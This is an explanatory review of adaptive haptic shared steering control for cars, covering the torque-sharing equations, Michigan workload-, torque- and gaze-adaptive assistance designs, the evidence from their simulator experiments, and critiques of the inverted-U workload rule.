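# Adaptive steering assistance that responds to driver workload, gaze and torque: designs and evidence

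## Sharing a steering wheel: what the assistance level does and why it might vary

Adaptive steering assistance changes how hard it pushes on the steering wheel during driving, depending on the driver's state. It is a type of haptic (touch-based) shared control, in which a driver and an automated steering system both apply torque (turning force, measured in newton metres, Nm) to one steering wheel. The system applies its torque through a motor, and the wheel moves according to the sum of the two torques. The driver can feel where the automation is steering from the direction and strength of its push. They can relax their hands and let the wheel turn, or resist by stiffening their arms and turning harder.

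The main alternative to shared control is traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns doing the same job. In *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) put most advanced commercial autopilots in this category. They identify its main drawback as drivers over-trusting the automation and then failing to take back the wheel when asked at short notice. Sharing the wheel removes the handover, but designers must then decide how hard the motor should push.

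### The torque equation

Weng, Luo and colleagues, in *Design and Evaluation of a Workload-Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Framework*, a 2020 paper from the University of Michigan, write the arrangement as

τ_c = τ_h + β × τ_a

Here τ_h is the torque from the human, τ_a is the torque from the automation, and τ_c is the combined torque that determines the steering angle. A controller compares the wheel's current angle with the angle it computed for following the road, and applies torque to reduce the difference. The factor β is the assistance level. In the Michigan baseline, β stays at 1, and the group tuned the controller so that the vehicle follows its path at this setting without help from the driver.

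Suppose a driver sees a box in the lane that the automation has not detected. The driver applies 1.2 Nm to the left, while the automation, holding its line, applies 1.0 Nm to the right before scaling by the assistance level.

| Assistance level β | Automation's torque at the wheel | Combined torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 Nm right | 1.1 Nm left |
| 1 | 1.0 Nm right | 0.2 Nm left |
| 1.9 | 1.9 Nm right | 0.7 Nm right |

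When the assistance opposes the driver with 0.1 Nm of torque, the driver feels a faint tug and steers almost freely. At 1 Nm the driver narrowly overcomes the assistance, but would need to apply 2.1 Nm to turn the wheel as decisively as at 0.1 Nm. At 1.9 Nm the wheel turns in the opposite direction to the one the driver intends. Based on pilot tests, Weng and colleagues put the most torque a driver can apply on their simulator at 1.7 Nm, which is not enough to overcome 1.9 Nm.

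If the driver is looking at a phone and applies no torque, the automation keeps the car on its path at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it has a tenth of the torque that the Michigan group tuned for the job, and the car may well drift. That setting is comfortable for an alert driver who disagrees with the automation, but it is close to useless for one who has stopped steering.

β scales only the automation's side of the sum. Whatever its value, the driver's own torque counts in full, so the driver always has some effect on the wheel even when it is too small to prevail.

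### Blending angles is a different thing

Some systems also combine two steering commands but do it behind the wheel, out of the driver's reach. Marcano and colleagues give the usual formula:

u = λ × u_a + (1 − λ) × u_d

The steering command combines the driver's command, u_d, with the automation's, u_a, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the automation's share. If the driver turns the steering wheel to 10 degrees left while the automation's command is 4 degrees right, λ = 0.5 gives a combined command of 3 degrees left. With λ = 0.8, the combined command is 1.2 degrees right, although the driver is still holding the steering wheel at 10 degrees left. This requires steer-by-wire, in which no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels.

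Weng (2022), in *Mutually Adaptive Shared Control between Human Operator and Autonomy in Ground Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that extends the Michigan work, distinguishes the two arrangements by where the control loop closes. With a common wheel, it closes at the wheel and the driver feels a push at once, whereas with blended angles it closes further on and the driver learns what the automation did only when the vehicle responds. According to Marcano and colleagues, a driver who applies enough force has final authority on a mechanically coupled wheel, while the automation has it in an uncoupled system. In the blending formula, the shares add up to 1, so any increase in the automation's share reduces the driver's by the same amount.

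### What assistance of fixed strength was found to do

Michigan researchers began working on the shared wheel in about 2001, when Steele and Gillespie's *Shared Control Between Human and Machine* proposed a steering wheel through which a driver could exert control and receive information at the same time. The early experiment that later designers cite most is Griffiths and Gillespie's *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005). Its assistance acted like a spring pulling the steering wheel toward the angle that would return the car to the road's centre line. The torque rose by 1.2 Nm per radian up to a cap of 0.82 Nm, which it reached when the wheel was about 39 degrees from the target. Griffiths and Gillespie set this cap well below the limits of human strength.

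Eleven people aged 20 to 63 drove a simulator at a constant 15 mph along a winding two-kilometre road. They had to follow the centre line and steer around 30 orange cylinders on it, which the automation could not sense. Each person drove with and without the spring in three conditions: plain driving, driving with a screen that stayed blank except when a key press showed the road for one second, and driving while pressing keys to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

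Path following improved with the spring in all three conditions. The typical distance from the centre line, measured only on stretches away from the cylinders, fell by 30% in plain driving, 41% with the blank screen and 38% with the tones. Drivers with the spring also asked for 29% fewer glimpses of the road and answered the tones 18 milliseconds sooner, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The tone task made lane keeping worse when drivers steered alone but not when they had the spring, so even this light assistance made up for the distraction.

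The assistance also made drivers hit more cylinders. In plain driving, the share of cylinders hit rose from 0.57% to 2.8%, or from about two hits to about nine across the whole group. With the blank screen it rose from 1.8% to 6.4%. In the tone condition the increase was small and could have been due to chance. Griffiths and Gillespie call this a natural consequence of assistance that keeps pulling the car towards the line where the obstacles stand. That is fair, but the torque never exceeded 0.82 Nm, so nobody was too weak to steer around them. More likely, drivers pushed a little too late or too gently, and perhaps looked less. If so, lowering the force would solve only part of the problem.

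Griffiths and Gillespie acknowledged that no single stiffness suits every situation. A stiff spring keeps the car in its lane despite wind gusts and road slope, but a driver may find it hard to overpower. A weak spring is easy to overpower but lets the car wander when the driver isn't steering. They suggested that the assistance could switch itself off and sound a warning when it detects an obstacle, though this helps only with obstacles that the automation can detect.

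The obvious solution is to vary the assistance level β, raising it when the driver is not up to steering and lowering it when a capable driver disagrees with the system. In a survey of earlier work, Weng identifies two kinds of such designs. Some adjust the assistance to the vehicle's state, for instance its distance from the lane centre or the time left before it crosses the line. Others adjust it to the driver's state, which requires a way to measure it.

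### Three signals from the driver

Steering torque is the easiest signal to measure, because a sensor on the steering shaft reads it directly. Designers usually normalise it by the maximum torque the driver can apply, so 0.85 Nm becomes 0.5 on the Michigan simulator. A large value suggests that the driver objects to the automation's steering. A value near zero is ambiguous, because drivers apply almost no torque both when they are content with the automation's steering and when they have fallen asleep.

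Gaze helps to separate those two. The usual measure is the eyes-on-road fraction, the share of a short time window during which the driver looks at the driving scene. A driver who looks ahead for three seconds out of five scores 0.6. Measuring this requires a camera or eye-tracking glasses, and where drivers look doesn't always show what they are paying attention to.

Workload is harder to define than gaze or torque. Weng cites one definition of workload as the part of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, and another as the relation between the resources a task demands and those the person can supply. The second makes clear that workload can rise while the road stays the same, because a tired driver has less to supply. In *Human Mental Workload* (2022), Longo, Wickens and colleagues surveyed several hundred papers and concluded that the field still has no universally accepted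 definition. They group measures of workload into self-report, task performance and bodily signals such as heart rate.

The best-known self-report measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Driving researchers were using it on real roads by the early 1990s. de Waard (1996), in *The measurement of drivers' mental workload*, mentions one such study in which a simplified version gave higher scores when drivers held a conversation at the wheel. Weng and colleagues used it more loosely, showing it to participants beforehand to explain what workload meant and then asking for one workload rating after each drive. Questionnaire answers arrive after the drive, too late to adjust β, so a working system has to estimate workload from something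 it can measure while the car is moving.

Such an estimate may not agree with the driver's own rating. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reviews work in which people's ratings and the readings from five kinds of physiological sensor were largely independent of one another. It also compares NASA-TLX scores with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. People who reported higher workload did reliably worse on only four of them. Among 173 people driving a simulator in fatiguing conditions, the scores' correlations with lane wandering and with speed of reaction to hazards were 0.00 and 0.02. These figures compare different people, and Matthews, De Winter and Hancock allow that workload and performance may be more closely related within one person over time. Still, the controller has to act on one driver's estimate at one moment,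 and there is little evidence that this estimate tracks how well that driver is steering.

### The inverted U and the rule drawn from it

Designers who use workload rely on an inverted-U curve, in which performance is best at moderate workload and poor when workload is very low or very high. Drivers with too much to do miss things. To explain poor performance at low workload, Weng cites researchers who argue that underloaded drivers underestimate how much effort the task still needs, or that their vigilance fades. Longo and colleagues describe another account, in which attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task demands little, leaving less available when something happens.

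HAVEit, a European Union project on highly automated driving, based a rule for dividing the driving task on the curve. Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues (2010) write in *Towards Highly Automated Driving* that the division should ideally relieve the driver in both overload and underload. Support is therefore high when workload is very low or very high and lower in between, which turns the curve upside down. Weng and colleagues applied this to β, with formulas that set its value for every combination of workload and torque.

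The HAVEit paper presents the rule only in one sentence and a figure. The project's prototype assessed drowsiness and distraction, from a camera and from the driver's steering and lane keeping, and used the result to suggest or request one of several automation modes. It did not vary steering torque by workload. The paper's experiment, with 16 drivers on a simulated motorway, tested how people take over when the automation reaches its limits, not whether support should follow a U-shaped curve. Drivers coped well when they could see the limit coming, but reacted later than manual drivers to sudden events that the system had missed.

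Weng traces the disputed curve, through later authors, to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 used electric shocks on mice to study how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of habit formation. Textbooks turned this into a general law about arousal and performance, and human-factors researchers extended it to workload. In *En artikkel for alle årstider*, Teigen (2017) looks back at his 1994 critique and recalls that he wrote it out of irritation at introductory books that kept repeating the law. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, examines the law's use in managing stress at work and finds that it "has no basis in empirical fact".

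That verdict now looks too strong for arousal. The University of Amsterdam's *Peak performance* (2024) describes experiments in which people made decisions about sights and sounds while researchers measured their pupil size, a sign of arousal. Participants performed best at moderate arousal. But arousal is not the same as workload, and none of the participants were driving.

Road evidence supports the two ends of the curve better than its shape. De Waard compared measures across six road studies and one simulator study. Some made driving more demanding, with phone calls or awkward junctions, and others impaired the driver, with alcohol, a sedating drug or hours at the wheel. He placed each condition on his version of the curve in advance, according to the load he expected, so the studies illustrate the curve but cannot confirm it. He did not expect excessive demand in any of them, which leaves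 the far right end untested. His version also has a broad flat top, over which drivers keep performance steady by trying harder, so it gives a designer no particular point at which β should be lowest.

He found that drivers reported more effort both when they used a phone and when they had taken the sedating drug. In any system that relies on ratings, a high rating can therefore come from either side of the curve. HAVEit's rule is unaffected because it prescribes strong support on both sides.

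The peak may also shift with the task and the driver. Longo and colleagues report that people do best at high arousal on simple tasks and at lower arousal on complex ones, and that skilled people peak at higher levels of complexity than unskilled people. If so, a motorway and a roundabout would need different curves, as would a novice and a taxi driver. In *Assessment of drivers' workload*, Brookhuis and de Waard regard both low and high workload as basic conditions for the errors behind most accidents, but concede that an exact relation between workload and accidents is hard to establish.

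Even if the curve were perfect, the left half of the rule, which gives an underloaded driver strong support, would be open to doubt. A bored driver steers badly, so strong support makes sense for the next few seconds. Over the next half hour, however, it leaves the driver with even less to do and may deepen the boredom. HAVEit's participants knew they might grow drowsy or inattentive at high levels of automation. One could argue just as well for giving an underloaded driver more of the steering.

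Weng and colleagues, who describe their assistance level as heuristically designed, also give a better reason for lowering it at moderate workload. They treat a moderately loaded driver's commands as more reliable, so the motor should give way sooner when such a driver steers against the automation. This argument requires drivers under moderate load to be right more often when they oppose the automation than drivers who are overloaded or half asleep, and an experimenter could check that by counting how often each group is right. It doesn't require the assistance curve to be symmetrical, or even to cover bored drivers.

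## Assistance set by workload and steering torque: the first Michigan design

Weng and colleagues turned this argument about reliability into a formula for the assistance level and tested it on eight drivers. Its inputs are the driver's workload, on a scale from 0 (underloaded) through 50 (moderate) to 100 (overloaded), and the normalised driver torque.

### The formula

An S-shaped curve, S(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x), appears in the formula twice. It stays close to 0 while x is below −6, passes 0.5 at x = 0 and stays close to 1 once x is above 6, so it joins two settings without a jump. Rearranged a little from the published version, the assistance level is

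β = 1 − (1 − m) × S(z)

m = 0.1 + 0.9 × S(0.3 × (|w − 50| − 25))

z = (60n − 18.6 − 8.4q) / (2.9 − 1.4q), where q = (w/50 − 1)²

Here w is the workload, n is the normalised torque, and m is the lowest value β can reach at a given workload. S(z) is the fraction of β's drop from 1 to m completed at a given torque, and q is 0 at moderate workload and 1 at both extremes.

When the driver applies no torque, β is 1 at any workload, because the automation has to steer alone. Weng gives the example of a driver with a moderate workload who could steer well but isn't engaged. Cutting the assistance would then leave nobody in control of the vehicle.

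Hands resting on a wheel apply a little torque even when the driver isn't trying to steer, so β stays near 1 until the torque passes a threshold. In pilot tests, moderately loaded drivers who had yielded completely still applied around 0.04 Nm, so their threshold is a normalised torque of 0.02. Weng and colleagues chose 0.3, or about 0.5 Nm, for underloaded and overloaded drivers, and joined the three thresholds with a quadratic curve.

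Beyond the threshold, β falls as the driver applies more torque, because the driver may be responding to an emergency that the automation has missed. For a driver under moderate workload, it falls as far as 0.1 but not to zero, so that the driver can still feel which way the automation is steering. Weng chose 0.1 by testing every setting from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the best performance. Since 0.1 was the lowest setting tested, the pilot study cannot show that performance would have been worse below it.

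At a normalised torque of 0.3 and moderate workload, z is (18 − 18.6) / 2.9, or −0.21, and S(z) is 0.45. With m at 0.10, β is 1 − 0.90 × 0.45, or 0.60. The table below shows β for other torques and workloads, calculated the same way.

| Normalised torque | Driver's torque | β at workload 50 | β at workload 75 | β at workload 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 Nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 Nm | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
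| 0.5 | 0.85 Nm | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.70 Nm | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

At every workload, the drop is nearly complete by a normalised torque of 0.6, roughly 1 Nm. β also changes abruptly with workload. For a driver pushing with full force, it is 0.14 at a workload of 65 and 0.96 at 85. A system that misestimated workload by 20 points in that range would give a driver who needed control of the wheel almost the opposite of the intended setting.

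### Overload takes away the override

At workload 100, β cannot fall below 0.9995, so it makes no practical difference whether the driver passes the threshold of 0.3. If the automation applies 1 Nm, the strongest driver on the simulator reduces that torque by 0.0005 Nm.

If the automation pushes the wheel the wrong way with 1 Nm, a moderately loaded driver can resist it with about 0.53 Nm, because that much driver torque lowers β to about 0.53. An overloaded driver needs the full 1 Nm, as with assistance of fixed strength. The formula is symmetric, so a bored driver at workload 0 who looks up and sees an obstacle also needs the full 1 Nm.

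This is hard to reconcile with the reason for reducing β. Weng and colleagues want strong pushes to succeed because emergencies may call for them, but drivers are likely to be overloaded in an emergency. Being able to overrule the automation is also much of the reason for sharing a wheel. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people drive a course on which some obstacles were invisible to the driver and others to the automation. The shared wheel gave better overall results than a scheme in which the driver pressed a button to take over and one in which the automation took over by itself.

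However, a startled or overwhelmed driver may fight a correct manoeuvre. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, compared weak and stiff automation in a simulator. Pedestrians, deer and vehicles stopped in the lane about one second ahead of the car, and the automation steered to avoid them. Sixteen drivers had weak automation, which applied 5.96 Nm for each radian between the wheel and its target, and another 16 had automation about three times as stiff. Drivers with the weak automation hit 29 of 128 obstacles, while those with the stiff automation hit 6 of 128.

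On the last drive, half of each group experienced a fault in which the automation swerved towards oncoming traffic for no reason. Seven of the eight drivers with stiff automation collided, compared with three of the eight with weak automation. The drivers with stiff automation reported recognising the fault but being unable to overpower the automation in time.

Strong assistance is therefore appropriate when the automation is steering correctly, but a driver's workload doesn't show whether it is. The Michigan formula gives an overloaded driver full assistance whether the automation is following the centre of the road or steering 0.8 m to one side of it. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues suggest reducing assistance when the automation has low confidence in its own judgement.

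The collision rate of seven in eight probably overstates the danger on the Michigan simulator. The automation there had a proportional gain of 5.5. If the unit is also newton metres per radian, full assistance was about as stiff as the weak version in the emergency study. Even at that stiffness, the automation would match the driver's estimated maximum of 1.7 Nm once the wheel was about 18 degrees from its target.

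### Eight students and a simulated truck

The participants were engineering students with an average age of about 23. Each drove a simulated HMMWV (a military truck) as if by remote control along eight tracks, which took about a minute and a half each. The automation controlled the speed and shared the steering with the driver. Drivers had to follow a dashed centre line and steer around obstacles that the automation could not detect.

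Weng and colleagues varied three factors, and every participant drove all eight combinations. Assistance was either adaptive or fixed at β = 1. The automation tracked either the true centre line or a line 0.8 m to one side, to imitate a perception error. The display refreshed either 20 or 2.5 times a second, and at the slower rate drivers had to infer what the truck was doing between frames.

The experimenters used refresh rate as a proxy for workload, counting the fast screen as moderate workload and the slow one as overload. They told the controller which screen was in use, so the experiment tested the rule without requiring the controller to measure or estimate the driver's workload.

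| Screen and automation | Driver's torque, adaptive | Driver's torque, fixed | Tracking error, adaptive | Tracking error, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz, no bias | 0.19 Nm | 0.18 Nm | 0.19 m | 0.18 m |
| 20 Hz, 0.8 m bias | 0.45 Nm | 0.99 Nm | 0.27 m | 0.32 m |
| 2.5 Hz, no bias | 0.17 Nm | 0.23 Nm | 0.26 m | 0.28 m |
| 2.5 Hz, 0.8 m bias | 0.44 Nm | 0.79 Nm | 0.48 m | 0.52 m |

With the fast screen and a biased automation, drivers needed less than half the torque. Without the bias it made no difference. At the 0.19 Nm that drivers applied on average, the formula gives a β above 0.98, so the two systems were practically the same.

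The size of the torque reduction in the biased result also roughly agrees with the formula. If drivers under fixed assistance had to apply 0.99 Nm to hold off the automation, the break-even calculation predicts a little over 0.5 Nm under the adaptive scheme, and they applied 0.45 Nm. Some reduction was expected in any case, because the rule weakens the automation the driver pushes against.

Drivers also needed less torque to steer around obstacles. With the fast screen and biased automation, for instance, they needed 0.43 Nm compared with 0.76 Nm. These figures exclude drives that the experimenters restarted because the participant hit an obstacle. The paper doesn't report the number of restarts, so it gives no evidence on whether the adaptive scheme prevented or caused collisions.

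Weng and colleagues found no significant difference between the schemes in workload, trust or tracking error, and concluded that the adaptive one saves effort without sacrificing performance. But a study of eight people is weak evidence that the schemes are equal. In the hardest condition, with the slow screen and the bias, drivers rated their workload at 11 with adaptive assistance and 15 with fixed assistance, a gap that a larger study might have confirmed. The tracking errors matter little for safety, because half a metre from the centre line is a small distance on a road 20 metres wide.

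The published p-values need a correction too. Weng and colleagues calculated them with 61 degrees of freedom, close to the total of 64 drives, which treats nearly every drive as independent evidence. Weng later gives 7, the appropriate number for eight people who each drove every condition, but keeps the old p-values. Recalculated with 7, the torque reductions remain clearly significant, and the p-value for the slow screen's effect on trust rises from 0.013 to about 0.04.

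A larger problem is that drivers' workload ratings rose with the automation's bias as well as with the slower screen refresh, which the experimenters had intended to raise them. Under fixed assistance, drivers rated the fast screen with a biased automation at 9.25 and the slow screen with an accurate one at 9.13. The controller treated the first as moderate workload and the second as overload, although the drivers found them about equally demanding. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their design ignores the workload caused by fighting the automation, and think that including it might improve the results. It might also worsen them. If fighting a faulty automation raises the workload score, and a higher score restores the automation's strength, the driver would lose the override because of the fault.

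Nobody tested the left half of the inverted U, where the driver is underloaded. Weng notes that neither of the thesis's methods for controlling workload produces an underloaded driver, so the rule that a bored driver gets strong assistance is based only on the curve.

A later design from the same group does not use workload. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a shared wheel to teach people to drive at racing speeds, and set the assistance before each practice run according to how well the learner has been driving. Learners trained this way drove better and more consistently than those who practised alone or always had full assistance. Performance is much easier to score than workload, but assistance that changes only between runs cannot adjust to a driver who is distracted for three seconds.

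### Results that the formula cannot produce

The slow-screen results do not fit the published formula. If the controller treated those drives as workload 100, β never fell below 0.9995, and the adaptive and fixed schemes were identical to within 0.05 per cent. Drivers should have applied the same torque with both, but they applied 0.44 Nm with one and 0.79 Nm with the other, a difference far larger than the standard errors of about 0.08 Nm. Weng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

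The controller may have used a workload value well below 100 for the slow screen, or a somewhat different formula from the published one. The torque figures look more like the moderate setting, for which the break-even calculation predicts about 0.5 Nm. Until this discrepancy is explained, the saving in effort at 2.5 Hz is not evidence about the published design. The well-supported claim is that, with the fast screen, drivers with a moderate workload found it easier to correct biased automation.

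### What workload adds to a torque-only rule

Since β responds to both torque and workload, the experiment could not show what workload contributed. Weng tested this in a pilot study with eight students and only the slow screen, reported in an appendix to the thesis. This ablation compared the original controller, which used both inputs, with a version that always assumed a moderate workload, so only torque could change β.

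| Automation | Controller | Tracking error | Driver's torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | Workload and torque | 0.22 m | 0.40 Nm |
| No bias | Torque only | 0.32 m | 0.37 Nm |
| 0.8 m bias | Workload and torque | 0.52 m | 0.82 Nm |
| 0.8 m bias | Torque only | 0.67 m | 0.48 Nm |

When the automation was accurate, including workload in the adaptation cut the tracking error by about a third, and the small difference in effort could have been due to chance. When the automation was biased, including workload cut the error by 23%, but drivers had to push 71% harder. Weng concludes that when drivers are overloaded, adapting to workload improves their driving but requires more effort from them.

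By the published formula, though, the controller with both inputs is simply fixed assistance at β = 1 when workload is 100. This time the data agree. With the bias, drivers produced 0.82 Nm and 0.52 m, almost exactly the 0.79 Nm and 0.52 m that the fixed scheme gave in the main experiment. So the ablation really compares assistance that never gives way with assistance that gives way when the driver pushes, and the contribution of workload was to switch the adaptation off. (Without the bias the match is poorer. Drivers in the pilot study applied 0.40 Nm, against 0.23 Nm in the main experiment, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.)

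According to Weng, tracking improves because extra torque from the automation, even when biased, steadies the truck as a damper would. An overloaded driver has little attention to spare, so the truck otherwise takes longer to settle after each correction.

Taken literally, this does not fit the controller. A damper resists movement in proportion to its speed, while a spring resists in proportion to distance from a resting point. The automation's torque is the sum of a spring-like part (gain 5.5), a part that builds up with accumulated error (gain 3), and a damping part (gain 0.13). If a driver swings the wheel from side to side once every two seconds around a fixed target, the damping part peaks at only about 7% of the spring-like part. At that pace, the accumulated part works against the damping part and is more than twice its size.

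The automation could also steady the truck by updating its target angle. It plans a new path from the truck's actual position and motion about every 0.22 seconds, while the driver gets a new picture only every 0.4 seconds, so it steers on more recent information. This too would mean that strong assistance keeps a truck from weaving, and there are reasons to expect that drivers with the slow screen did weave. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* by Chen and Thropp (2007), which covers more than 50 studies, puts the threshold for many tasks at around 15 frames a second, six times the rate of the slow screen. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022), a study of remote driving, attributes oversteering and repeated correction to delayed visual feedback.

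But then the poor picture would be causing the weaving, and mental overload would only accompany it. A driver busy with a phone call can still see the road clearly and may not need steadying. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could keep the screen at 20 Hz and load the driver with mental arithmetic. If strong assistance no longer improved tracking, the benefit in the pilot study would have come from compensating for a bad display.

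The torque-only rule may also have caused some of the trouble that full assistance appeared to fix. Suppose the automation pushes with 1 Nm against a driver who is applying close to the break-even torque of 0.53 Nm. β falls so steeply there that another 0.1 Nm from the driver removes about 0.27 Nm of resistance, which shifts the balance at the wheel by 0.37 Nm. The wheel gives way suddenly, which is awkward for a driver who will not see the effect for up to 0.4 seconds. Drivers in the biased torque-only condition averaged 0.48 Nm, which is within this steep range. With the fast screen in the main experiment, the same rule caused no such difficulty, and the tracking error was only 0.27 m. Testing a third controller with β fixed at, for example, 0.5 would help show whether the rule was responsible, because its assistance is weak but never gives way.

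Weng's two measures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Tracking error is the average distance from the centre line regardless of side, so a driver who stays 0.67 m to one side, partly giving in to the automation, can score the same as one who swings back and forth across the line. The damper explanation requires swinging. If drivers were drifting towards the automation's line, the benefit of full assistance would be harder to explain, because a stronger push towards that line ought to make the drift worse unless drivers resisted harder, which they did. The simulator recorded the truck's position a hundred times a second in the main experiment. If the pilot study kept the same records, the signed average position and the spread around it would distinguish the two explanations.

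The pilot study also tested only centre-line following, where strong assistance is least likely to cause problems, and did not measure obstacle avoidance. The 71% rise in effort came from resisting a 0.8 m error that drivers had the whole track to get used to. The main experiment gives some idea of the effort needed to avoid obstacles. With the slow screen, fixed assistance and biased automation, drivers applied an average of 1.01 Nm while steering around obstacles, against 0.79 Nm while following the line. Weng and colleagues do not report how often those drivers hit an obstacle.

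## Adding gaze and measured workload: the second Michigan design

The first Michigan controller did not measure workload, because the experimenters specified which screen the driver had. Its formula also has a weakness when drivers are distracted. If a moderately loaded driver pushes on the wheel while reading a message, the formula counts the push as deliberate resistance and cuts the assistance to as little as a tenth, even though the driver is not watching the road.

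The group addressed both problems in its next design, described in *A workload adaptive haptic shared control scheme for semi-autonomous driving* (Luo, Weng and colleagues, 2021). The design estimated workload from the driver's eye movements during the drive and added the eyes-on-road fraction as a third input.

### Estimating workload from four seconds of gaze

Drivers sat in front of two screens, one showing the road and the other showing sets of images that they had to check for threats. Eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze 30 times a second. The estimator uses the latest four seconds of gaze data, about 120 points, to classify the driver's workload as moderate or high.

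It does this with two hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of observations as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states. Here each state corresponds roughly to a place where the driver's gaze tends to land, and the model describes it as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The model also includes the probabilities of staying in each state or moving to another between one gaze point and the next. If the probability of staying were 0.98, for example, the gaze would rest in one place for about 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds at 0.95.

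The group trained one model on gaze recorded under moderate workload and the other on gaze recorded under high workload. For a new four-second gaze trace, the estimator calculates the trace's probability under each model, summing over all possible sequences of hidden states. It then outputs the workload level whose model gives the higher probability.

According to Weng, this estimator had a precision of 0.668 (the share of traces given a label that were labeled correctly) and a recall of 0.660 (the share of traces belonging to a label that received it). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.664. Guessing between two equally common levels would score about 0.5, so the estimator did better than chance but still misclassified about one trace in three.

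A later estimator did better. In *Real-time Workload Estimation Using Eye Tracking*, Luo, Weng and colleagues recorded 24 students on the same kind of simulator and trained a separate model for each of four eye signals. For each of 50 random splits, they trained the models on 18 participants and tested them on the other six.

| Eye signal | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Path of the gaze (hidden Markov models) | 0.653 |
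| Position and length of each fixation (a pause of the gaze) | 0.674 |
| Summary figures, such as the number of fixations | 0.745 |
| Change in pupil size | 0.772 |
| All four combined | 0.823 |

The combined estimator uses Bayes' rule. For each workload level, it weights each model's evidence by how often that model was right and wrong on a separate validation set, then multiplies the results for the four signals. A model that often confuses the two levels therefore has little influence. Training on a person's own earlier drives raised the average score to 0.85, though individual scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95.

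Pupil size is the most accurate single signal but also the most likely to fail on the road, because pupils respond to light as well as to mental effort. The participants sat in constant room lighting, and the experimenters first measured each person's resting pupil size while they looked at a white wall. Luo and colleagues concede that the pupil method does not suit outdoor driving, where light can change dramatically, so the published score of 0.82 is probably an upper limit for this estimator in a car.

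### What the estimator learned to recognise

The group labelled workload "moderate" when drivers had 6.5 seconds to judge each set of images and "high" when they had 1.5 seconds. In a six-person pilot study, participants rated the 1.5-second version as more demanding. The estimator therefore learned to distinguish drivers doing a hurried visual task on a neighbouring screen from drivers doing a leisurely one.

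That is narrower than workload in general. A driver in a difficult phone conversation has no second screen to look at, and earlier research by Recarte and Nunes, reviewed in the estimator paper, found that drivers' gaze becomes more concentrated during mental tasks. An estimator trained on glances between screens could well classify such a driver as moderately loaded. Luo and colleagues say they do not know whether their method recognises workload from other causes, such as traffic, weather or road curvature.

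*A Novel Human–Machine Shared Control Strategy with Adaptive Authority Allocation* (2026) describes a similar system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and offers some evidence about what these estimators detect. Drivers had to watch for cyclists emerging from behind parked cars. The most informative feature for detecting this task was horizontal gaze position, that is, whether the driver was looking to the side. The resulting classifier scored 0.724.

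If the Michigan estimator works the same way, the formula for β may count the same glances twice. The estimator calculates workload and the eyes-on-road fraction from the same four seconds of data, and a driver who keeps turning to the images is likely to score high on workload and low on eyes-on-road, both of which raise β.

The two experiments also classified similar workload ratings differently. In the first, drivers with the slow screen and accurate automation rated their workload at 8 to 9, and the controller treated them as overloaded. In the second, drivers with the leisurely image task gave almost the same ratings, but the researchers labelled their workload moderate. The formula treats these two states in opposite ways, although the ratings are only roughly comparable because the participants were different people.

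### The formula with gaze added

The assistance level is now the sum of two parts:

β = base level + increment

increment = 0.1 × (0.1 × |w − 50| + 5)^(1 − e) − 0.1

The base level is the β of the first design, calculated from workload w and the driver's torque. The increment depends on w and on e, the eyes-on-road fraction. The constants here are from Weng's thesis. The preprint, *A Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Scheme for Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2020), gives different constants for the base level.

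When the driver watches the road the whole time, e is 1 and the exponent is 0, so the increment is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. When the driver never looks at the road, the exponent is 1, so the increment is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.40 at moderate workload and 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.90 at either extreme. Weng chose 0.40 after a pilot study.

| Eyes-on-road fraction | Increment, workload 50 | Increment, workload 100 | β at workload 50, no torque | β at workload 50, full torque | β at workload 100, any torque |
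|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 1.90 |

The increment grows slowly at first, so a driver who looks away half the time receives less than a third of the maximum. Only a driver who looks away the whole time receives all of it.

The change makes sense for the problem that prompted it. A moderately loaded driver who pushes hard on the wheel without looking now faces half the automation's torque instead of a tenth. Such pushes were quite possible in this experiment because drivers answered the image task by pulling levers on the steering wheel.

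However, the formula also adds the increment when β is already 1, which is enough for a driver who has let go of the wheel. A β of 1.9 is equivalent to raising all the controller's gains by 90%. The automation then corrects small errors more sharply if it is accurate, but holds the vehicle more firmly on the wrong line if it is following one.

The extra torque also makes the automation harder to override. At β = 1.9, a driver's strongest push of 1.7 Nm cancels only 0.9 Nm of the automation's own torque. By the estimate used for the first design, the automation produces that much once the wheel is about 9 degrees from its target, half the angle needed under fixed assistance. Capping the sum at 1 would have solved the original problem without this side effect.

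### When the workload estimate is wrong

Suppose a moderately loaded driver is watching the road and sees the automation drifting towards the verge. The driver pushes against it as hard as possible, so β should fall to 0.10. If the estimator has misclassified the driver as overloaded, β stays at 1.00, and the driver meets ten times the intended resistance.

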